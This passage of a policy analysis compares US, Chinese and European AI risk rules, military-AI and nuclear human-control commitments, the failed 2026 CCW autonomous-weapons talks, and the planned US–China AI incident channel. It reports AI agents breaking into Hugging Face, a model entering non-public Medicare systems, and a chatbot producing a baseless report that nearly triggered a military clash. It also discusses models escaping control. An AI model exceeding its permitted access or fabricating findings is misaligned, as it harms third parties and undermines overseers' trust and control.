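"Dangerous capabilities" covers the catastrophic risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy and self-replication. The rules overlapped on these risks only as much as on bias and discrimination, and less than on transparency. This appears to count against the common-ground claim, which implies that the rules should overlap most on catastrophic risks.

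The amount of overlap varied by risk. Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong overlap" on chemical and biological weapons and some common ground on cyberattacks. They found limited recognition of persuasion as a risk in the Chinese documents, although Chinese rules have long covered algorithms that can mobilise the public. Self-replication and escape from human oversight came up in China too, but Americans discussed them far more. Much of the gap was therefore a difference in attention, which doesn't necessarily mean that either country denied the risks it seldom mentioned.

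Even on chemical weapons, Chinese and American evaluators tested for different things. CAICT, the Chinese state research academy, placed hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. A content test checks whether a model gives a forbidden answer, while an American uplift test checks whether it helps someone more than the internet would. A model that quoted a chemistry textbook might therefore fail the content test but pass the uplift test. The reverse might be true of a model that refused to name any poison but corrected a terrorist's laboratory mistakes. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 standard but removed them from a later draft.

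The study's design also affects its ranking. About 85% of the American passages come from the executive branch, many of them from Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, while nearly half of the Chinese passages come from companies. The study therefore partly compares what the American government wanted with what Chinese companies wrote. The researchers also did not formally measure how consistently they coded the passages.

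The privacy result would best support the view that ethics divides the two countries, but it is the least reliable. The team considered only documents about AI and acknowledges that it may have missed agreement in related laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, China's main privacy law.

The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, before TC260 had published any version of its framework. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A new comparison would probably find much more about loss of control in Chinese documents and much less in American federal ones. The overlap could still be moderate, but with China now covering loss of control more than the US government does, the reverse of before.

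A more durable finding is that the two countries' documents overlapped more on risks than on policies. Only one of the eight risks had weak overlap, but five of the policies did, including risk assessments, liability and the disclosure of information. Both countries worried that users know too little about AI systems, but they had different ideas about what companies should disclose. They agreed at the second of the five levels and disagreed at the fourth, on one of the least dramatic subjects in the study. Siddiqui's employer, the Safe AI Forum, supports the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, so it would not have wished for this finding.

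### Four risks that "nobody disputes"

The boldest recent claim of agreement comes from the Strategic Foresight Group, a research organisation led by Sundeep Waslekar. Its report *The Essential Convergence*, which it planned to launch in Geneva on 6 July 2026, argues that policymakers in very different political systems are arriving at the same short list. GCSP's article presents the list under a heading about four risks that nobody disputes:

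- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems
- help with biological and chemical weapons
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- highly autonomous systems that their operators can't reliably predict or control

These are almost exactly the EU's four systemic risks, without the radiological and nuclear part of CBRN. As the table shows, all three systems recognise the first two, with meanings close enough for officials to discuss the same test results. A Tsinghua collection, *Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Effects on International Security* (2026), has a chapter on whether China and the United States can curb such misuse together.

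Persuasion does not belong on a list of undisputed risks. The two American state laws don't cover it, and the Chinese and European definitions would classify the Tiananmen chatbot differently. Waslekar's group could keep it on the list by limiting it to covert campaigns against another country, but that is a much narrower risk than "large-scale persuasion".

Loss of control is the hardest of the four risks to judge, and GCSP's article calls it the most debated. All three systems list it somewhere. But as Zheng recounts, Trump rejected the call by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, and said people were exaggerating the danger. His adviser David Sacks dismissed such warnings as doomsday talk. California's legislature and China's standards committee are therefore closer to each other on this risk than either is to the White House.

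The article also finds agreement on measures, but the details match less closely. It proposes that governments reserve their strictest attention for models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations (individual calculations). South Korea and California use 10²⁶ as a reference point. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, has high-impact capabilities. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the strictest European rules but below the proposed range. TC260 grades risks by where a system is used, its level of intelligence and how widely it is used, which computing power reflects only indirectly.

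Reporting deadlines also differ. The article suggests about 72 hours for serious incidents, which is New York's rule. California normally allows 15 days, and the European Code sets deadlines between 2 and 15 days depending on the harm. Negotiators could agree on a deadline quickly if they wanted to, because deadlines, unlike the meaning of manipulation, don't involve constitutional principles.

The lists may also overlap partly because members of the small circle behind the scientists' statements helped write them. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the European Code, and Concordia AI co-wrote the Shanghai framework, so the European and Chinese lists are not fully independent.

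### *Qiushi* on survival and red lines

On 27 November 2026, the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). The short essay argues both sides of the question about common ground. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with what people expect and even threaten human survival. It adds that no country can deal with such risks alone.

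According to the essay, views differ with culture, social system and stage of development: Europe and the United States start from the rights of the individual, while developing countries balance individual rights against the public interest and care more about a fair chance to develop. States therefore draw different ethical red lines on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data, and a shared willingness to govern AI does not automatically produce specific, compatible rules.

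The two passages are compatible. The essay includes survival among the dangers that cross every border and does not include loss of control among the disputed red lines. On this reading, it supports the common-ground claim. It is also more careful than most statements of the claim because, like the 44 documents, it places the difficulty in moving from agreement that something must be done to agreement on rules.

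The essay lists deepfakes both among the shared dangers, citing fake recordings of politicians that stirred up opinion in several countries in 2026, and among the subjects on which red lines differ. Both classifications are reasonable, because states all object to fake recordings of their own leaders but disagree about who may decide that a recording is harmful and remove it.

The cultural explanation is less convincing. It groups the United States with Europe as defenders of individual rights, although they differ sharply over manipulation and over how much regulation companies should bear. It also assigns "the broad mass of developing countries" a single view of the public interest, which many Indian or Brazilian lawyers would dispute. The essay cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87% of large models and 91% of venture capital in the industry. A poorer country might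 reasonably object to Western rules because of that concentration, whatever its culture's view of the individual.

Chinese diplomats also gain from the cultural explanation. If red lines depend on a country's culture and stage of development, foreigners have little standing to criticise Chinese surveillance or censorship, while China can still ask them to cooperate on survival. The warning about survival could still be sincere, because a government can use culture to deflect criticism and also be frightened of a catastrophe.

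*Qiushi* is an authoritative outlet, but the essay on its website does not bind Chinese companies, and the essay's wording on survival is stronger than anything in China's binding rules for AI developers. Perhaps its most telling choice is to list autonomous weapons with deepfakes and data as ethical disagreements, although an earlier paragraph warns that an algorithm's misjudgement could rapidly escalate a war.

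## Human control over nuclear weapons and military AI

The United States and China have a one-sentence agreement that people, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, although the *Qiushi* essay treats autonomous weapons as a subject on which cultures disagree. Since 2014 a much larger group of states has discussed whether a similar principle should apply to weapons that choose their own targets, but in November 2026 these states could not agree to start negotiating a treaty.

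### The nuclear promise in Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House summary, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary contained the same commitment in very similar words. Both summaries added that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, without explaining what that would involve.

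China had been reluctant to promise human control over nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Before Biden and Xi met in California in 2023, newspapers expected them to make a similar promise, but they agreed only to hold talks on AI. In May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western promise. China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States that July over arms sales to Taiwan. In September it declined to endorse a summit text that included the nuclear principle among many others.

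Chinese officials usually answer American proposals on nuclear weapons by pointing to the much larger American arsenal and asking Washington to promise, as China does, never to use nuclear weapons first. They accepted the principle of human control once it was presented on its own and in a narrower form, so their earlier reluctance does not mean that China wanted machines to decide.

The narrower Lima wording does not cover the information behind the decision. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this a false alarm and told his superiors so. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. If software had done Petrov's job and confirmed the attack, the Lima wording would have allowed it, because Soviet leaders would still have made the final decision themselves. The Western promise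 of 2022, on a natural reading, would have ruled it out.

The Lima statement also did not cover conventional weapons or cyberattacks on command systems. It did not bind Russia, and neither the United States nor China offered the other a way to check its compliance.

### The understanding in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in a television interview that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. Only the first wording would cover a single drone strike.

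The Chinese record does not settle which he meant. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, as Chinese leaders had often said before. It does not mention military decisions, and it presents the statement on AI as Xi's own view, not as something the two leaders agreed. This isn't a denial, since a short summary can omit a real agreement. But both governments published the same commitment after Lima, while the specific version after Shenzhen came from only one side, and from a minister who does not run the armed forces.

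Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The details matter because a person can be "involved" without deciding very much. A general who ordered a major campaign but reviewed none of the individual targets would still be involved in it. The American military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to press investigations described in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. One officer approving all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and ten officers sharing the work would have 36 seconds.

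Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, which is very close to the claim that avoiding AI catastrophe is common ground. In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack targets without human approval for each attack. With an ordinary remote-controlled drone, an operator decides when to fire. States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), India, Israel, Russia and the United States have exploited this rule.

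Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the others. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes António Guterres calling for both, as "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2021 proposal, states would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those designed to attack people. They would restrict the rest by target, area and time, and a person would have to be able to intervene.

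China also distinguishes between unacceptable and acceptable autonomous weapons, but it draws the line somewhere else. Its papers of 2018 and 2022 give an unacceptable weapon five features:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes in or controls any part of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of the conditions or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and can develop beyond what people expected.

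The Red Cross would ban a drone that recognises people by their body heat and attacks them without human approval, even if its operator could call it back. China would allow it because the operator can stop it. The only weapon that clearly has all five features in China's definition of an unacceptable weapon is one that no sensible army would want, since it might attack its own side and nobody could switch it off. China can therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons without giving up anything it is likely to build. *Bot Mutiny* lists China among the states willing to accept a new protocol in 2026, but that willingness is hard to interpret without knowing which weapons China expected the protocol to cover.

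The United States and Russia have both long argued that the existing laws of war are enough. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every attack.

A large majority of states want new rules. The General Assembly's disarmament committee has approved a resolution on these weapons each autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia |
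|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |

China abstained from the UN vote on autonomous weapons in 2023, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023*. It abstained again when the full General Assembly voted in December 2024, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In 2026 the resolution had 163 supporters, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The American vote changed after a presidential election, as the American position did at the AI summits. But the Biden administration had also opposed a treaty, and voting for more discussion committed it to very little.

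### The 2026 review conference

By September 2026, 130 states had expressed support for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 76 states, including some outside that group, were ready to negotiate on the basis of a text drafted by a group of government experts. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that on 5 September the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. They left the decision on treaty talks to a review conference in November.

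The conference met in Geneva in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how the wording became weaker on the last night. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. This became a "framework protocol", and then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether the result would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions".

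The result is two more years of talks, with no commitment to binding rules. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats quoted in the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate stalling but said the Americans were looking for a compromise. Still, The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) lists the United States with Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. According to Bot Mutiny, the American side mentioned in Geneva that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, but it remained reluctant to accept a treaty.

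Culture explains states' positions here as poorly as it did at the Paris summit. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the negotiations. New Zealand is culturally close to the United States, but it has no large autonomous weapons programme to protect.

### Summits on responsible military AI

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The summits produce voluntary declarations and don't need unanimity. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, writes that they have produced declarations endorsing human control over critical military technologies.

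The United States and China have stopped endorsing the summit texts on military AI. Both were among the roughly 60 countries that endorsed the first text, in The Hague in 2023. The hosts had not invited Russia. About 60 countries also endorsed the text at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China declined to do so, two months before Lima. The Seoul text included the nuclear principle. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

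The A Coruña text was voluntary, so the consensus rule and the fear of a binding treaty can't explain these refusals. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while rivals move ahead. This concern about relative gains applies even to a voluntary promise if a government intends to keep it.

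### Why the nuclear promise was easier

The Lima promise put neither country at much of a military disadvantage. Each has nuclear weapons on submarines, which are very hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so a leader who takes a few more minutes to decide can still retaliate. Human control can be a far greater disadvantage on a battlefield. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can find its own target keeps working when the link fails, and an army that insisted on a human decision for every attack would lose that advantage.

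The promise also matched what both armed forces already did. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 had committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop", and China's leaders have always kept very tight control over their warheads. But human control may weaken in practice. The Pentagon believes that China is developing the ability to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land. Leaders would then have only minutes to judge an alarm, and would depend heavily on the software that had checked it.

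The lack of inspections is less serious than it would be for biological weapons. A government gains little by secretly giving a machine the power to retaliate, because the system can't deter adversaries who don't know about it. Automated warning and planning systems, however, could be useful even in secret, and the Lima sentence does not mention them.

Leaving terms undefined also helped states agree. Two governments can both affirm "human control" without settling how much time a person must have to decide, what information they must see, or whether being able to cancel an attack is enough. States argued over single words until dawn in Geneva, where these details would determine which drones an army may buy.

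The comparison between Lima and Geneva is not entirely fair, because agreement in Lima required the consent of two governments and agreement in Geneva required the consent of 128. Russia might well have blocked a nuclear promise too if it had taken part in the Lima talks. Some campaigners now want willing states to negotiate a treaty outside the UN convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single state could then block the treaty, but the states most likely to build autonomous weapons could decline to join.

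In *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), Li Yan, a researcher at a Chinese state institute, recommends starting with what states have most in common and using "small cooperation" to drive "large mechanisms". If Bessent's account is right, Shenzhen is a modest example, since it extends the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other major operations. But it is less precise than Lima, and it did not make either government more willing to accept the seven countries' proposal that week.

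### Dignity and accidental war

People object to autonomous weapons for reasons that would lead to different rules. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, a person killed by an algorithm is wronged even if the attack was lawful, because nobody weighed the value of that person's life. Critics reply that artillery also kills people whose lives nobody weighed individually, and that being shot by a frightened young soldier isn't obviously more dignified.

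The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* reports that supporters of the technology argue it could reduce human error and the risk to soldiers. Suppose soldiers mistakenly kill 20 civilians in 1,000 attacks and a machine kills 10 in the same number. Anyone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths should prefer the machine, but someone who shares Heyns's view could still refuse it. More data about accuracy would not resolve this disagreement, which is about AI ethics and depends on an idea of dignity that people understand differently.

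States can fear accidental war without agreeing about human dignity. A machine that never harmed a civilian could still start a war by sinking the wrong ship. If Chinese and American drones were patrolling near Taiwan with instructions to return fire immediately, one faulty sensor could start a battle before any officer knew about it. The two presidents would still control their nuclear weapons, as they promised in Lima, but they would be deciding whether to use them in the middle of a war neither had chosen. Greminger, who warns that AI could raise the odds of nuclear war, thinks a shared instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible even where formal regulation fails.

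Diplomats usually combine the two objections. The 2024 resolution mentioned "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives" together, as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The group's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that the 2025 text also warned of an arms race, miscalculation and escalation. A vote for either resolution therefore doesn't show which worry motivated a government, though most states were evidently not put off by the ethical language. Russia and the United States objected to binding rules as such, so dignity doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for them.

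A 2025 resolution from the same session, on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems, provides a rough test of whether states agree more easily on catastrophe than on ethics. The danger threatens everyone and raises few questions about dignity, so if they do, this resolution should have received more support than the one on autonomous weapons. The committee approved it by only 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia, Britain, France and the United States voted against it, although the last three had promised human control over nuclear decisions three years earlier. China did not vote against it. The opponents may have objected to particular passages, or to other states discussing their command systems at all. Most of the 118 supporters had no nuclear weapons, so they had nothing to change under the resolution.

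## The United States–China talks on AI in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them in California. Diplomats and security officials led both delegations. According to the two governments' accounts, the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

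The next official dialogue on AI came 28 months later. In the meantime, the two presidents promised in Lima to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, and Chinese and Western scientists met three more times. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi discussed starting an AI dialogue but did not formally agree to one, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The summit did create a Board of Trade, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), so the two governments could set up a standing body quickly when they wanted one.

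### New York and Washington

By September there were new reasons to talk. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on 18 September CNN reported that an AI error had nearly caused a clash between the two countries. Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, recounts the incident. That spring, during the American conflict with Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

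Two days after CNN's report, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, for eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Wang suggests that the near miss led to what they discussed, but neither government has connected the two, and two days is little time to prepare a diplomatic proposal.

Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that China had not yet said whether it accepted. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Finance and trade officials were therefore in charge of a subject that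 diplomats and security officials had handled in Geneva. This made the talks part of a regular schedule of meetings that both governments wanted to keep, but it also made them easier to suspend in a dispute over tariffs.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which led to a three-sentence agreement on AI. Each government published its own version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

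| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

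"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) uses only "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless as long as Trump means the same thing by both terms. But most researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, so a later American government could argue that an ordinary model's escape was not a "super intelligence" incident.

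*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Greer said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments", and that Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", with the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. The two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who valued the summit mainly for setting up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

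It's not clear how firm the agreement on the channel was. A week later, The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026) still described the channel as a proposal by Bessent that assumed Beijing would agree. Bessent thought China had suddenly realised how dangerous its own open-source models could be. If he was right, China came to the talks because it saw more danger than before, without any change in its values.

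### Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. He did not commit the United States to slowing down, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) quotes him as cautioning that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement had not mentioned model testing.

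Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Three days later, on 19 November, Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen. The most specific reported result of the meeting is Bessent's account of an understanding on military decisions. Xinhua reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", but does not say whether it will cover AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the presidents agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. The Chinese record does not mention minimum guardrails, so the reported agreement may have been only a friendly conversation.

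It is also unclear whether the November round took place. On 17 November the governments had not announced a date for it. A week later, a picture caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as due that month, and no public account of it had appeared by early December. The two governments may have held it quietly, postponed it or counted the presidents' hour in Shenzhen as the round. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will also need to address their trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

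### An undefined incident channel

Neither government has said who will answer alerts sent through the warning channel. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) lists two other gaps: which incidents would count and what either side should do after an alert. It also reports that Bessent gave no starting date in his November remarks. Wang thinks the main dispute is over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, because China will not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

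Chinese commentators have asked for more detail than the Americans have offered in public. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, cites someone involved on the Chinese side who said there was too little time in September to discuss specifics. It proposes that the next round settle what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. It also proposes that the two sides then agree which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report. A penalty for failing to report would move the channel from the fourth level of agreement towards the fifth, where somebody checks compliance.

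Three incidents from 2026 show how much depends on the definition:

- *The attack on Hugging Face.* Bessent's November wording covers any serious incident involving a country's own models, so the United States would have had to report it. His September wording covered threats to national security, and an attack by one company's agents on another company might not have qualified.
- *The cargo ship.* No model escaped or attacked anything. A chatbot made a mistake and people nearly acted on it. A warning could have prevented a clash only if the Americans had told China about a secret operation against a Chinese ship before carrying it out.
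- *The Australian health records.* In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The victim was a third country, which neither version of the agreement mentions.

Governments may also learn of an incident too late to give a prompt warning, because companies run the models. California normally gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, and federal law imposes no general duty to report. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, sees the absence of private companies as a key weakness of the plan.

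Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Suppose an American model escapes and breaks into a Chinese bank. An American official tells China that nobody ordered the break-in, but an official covering up a real attack would say the same thing. If China initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the break-in was deliberate, the explanation alone should not change that estimate.

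Now suppose the message also includes what China needs to stop the model. Officials would always send this after an accident, but after a deliberate attack they might send it only one time in ten. The chance that the attack was deliberate then falls to

(20% × 10%) ÷ (20% × 10% + 80% × 100%) = about 2%.

The channel could prevent a war scare, but it would work much better if the two sides had agreed in advance on what technical information to send. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive information. However, the details needed to stop a runaway model might well be sensitive.

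Like the 1963 hotline, the channel requires neither side to give up a weapon or a lead. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it depends only on both sides acknowledging shared vulnerabilities, not on strategic trust. This is a modest form of the common-ground claim. But earlier lines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after the Americans shot down a Chinese balloon. Better equipment won't solve this problem, because a government can refuse to answer as a way of showing anger.

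### Chips and copied models

The dispute over chips has shifted with changes of government and policy. If cultural differences kept the two countries from going further, the obstacles should outlast such changes. Trump's administration withdrew Biden's broad export rule in 2025, let China buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, and then tightened the controls in November 2026. AsiaOne reports that the latest measures also cover chips in foreign data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chips.

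American officials kept export controls out of the September talks. This probably made the talks easier to start, but any agreement to limit large training runs would probably have to deal with chips.

China has started to use export controls too. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that China's commerce and science ministries have proposed controls on 23 more AI-related technologies, partly because such technology might escape control or spread improperly. The US and Chinese governments both defend their own export controls as a safety measure, so they don't seem to be divided by culture on this subject.

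A concern for relative gains explains the dispute better. The political scientist Joseph Grieco (1988) expressed this concern in a formula,

U = V − k × (W − V),

where V is a state's own gain from a deal, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose a chip deal is worth 5 to the United States and 9 to China. If k is 0.5, the Americans value the deal at 5 − 2 = 3 and accept it. If k is 2, they value it at 5 − 8 = −3 and refuse, even though they would have made money.

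The value of k depends largely on what the other state might do with its advantage. Washington has seldom worried about how much the Dutch earn from the machines that make advanced chips, except when those machines were sold to China. The formula also partly supports the common-ground claim. If a catastrophe took 100 from each side, W − V would be zero, so even a government preoccupied with its rival's gains would count the whole loss. But precautions against a catastrophe rarely burden both sides equally.

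The accusation that Chinese firms copy American models is also mostly political and commercial. The alleged method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than building one from scratch. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China called the accusation groundless, according to Lim and Kok, but still sent He Lifeng to New York twelve days later.

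Developers in both countries seem readier to take other people's work than to let others take theirs, so the dispute does not seem to come from different attitudes to intellectual property. American companies trained their own models on enormous numbers of books and web pages without asking permission, and many authors have sued them. Distillation also raises a safety problem, because the copy may acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. American companies will therefore be reluctant to show Chinese testers anything that would make copying easier, even in safety tests.

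### The fear that caution helps the other side

Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). In September he gave a similar reason for his reluctance to add guardrails, and his adviser Michael Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI outright in New Delhi. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has also repeatedly dismissed the fear that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control. Trump therefore disagrees with advocates of a slowdown about both whether the risk is real and how much to give up to avoid it.

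This obstacle is political. American distrust of international bodies is older than Trump, and the Senate kept the country out of the League of Nations. But the United States also proposed the Baruch Plan and, under Biden, signed the Bletchley Declaration. In Politico's poll, even Trump's voters leaned slightly towards slowing AI down.

Chinese officials have the opposite worry, that safety measures will keep China behind. Lim and Kok report that Beijing takes safety seriously but has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. George Chen, a partner at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, told them that China sees America's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem. Yuyuan Tantian insists that China should take full part in any discussion of AI, which suggests a fear that others will write the rules.

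The headline of Seth (2026) summarizes what Bessent said in June: *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). He then led the talks on shared risks. A Chinese official could conclude from this, without any unfamiliar philosophy, that the Americans cared more about their lead than about those risks.

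Chinese suspicion is partly cultural, because of historical memory. Chinese schools teach that foreign powers humiliated the country for a century after the Opium Wars, partly because it had fallen behind in technology, so a demand to stop catching up is likely to cause particular offence. The suspicion is also political, since the government chooses how to teach this history and has good political reasons to keep the memory fresh. Recent American policy has probably influenced the suspicion more than historical memory has.

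Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column in Caixin, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If each country bound its own companies to the same duties at the same time, this could avoid some of the suspicion, but not all of it, because even an equal delay could favour whichever company was ahead at the start or give the other time to catch up.

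### Fear of the rival's government

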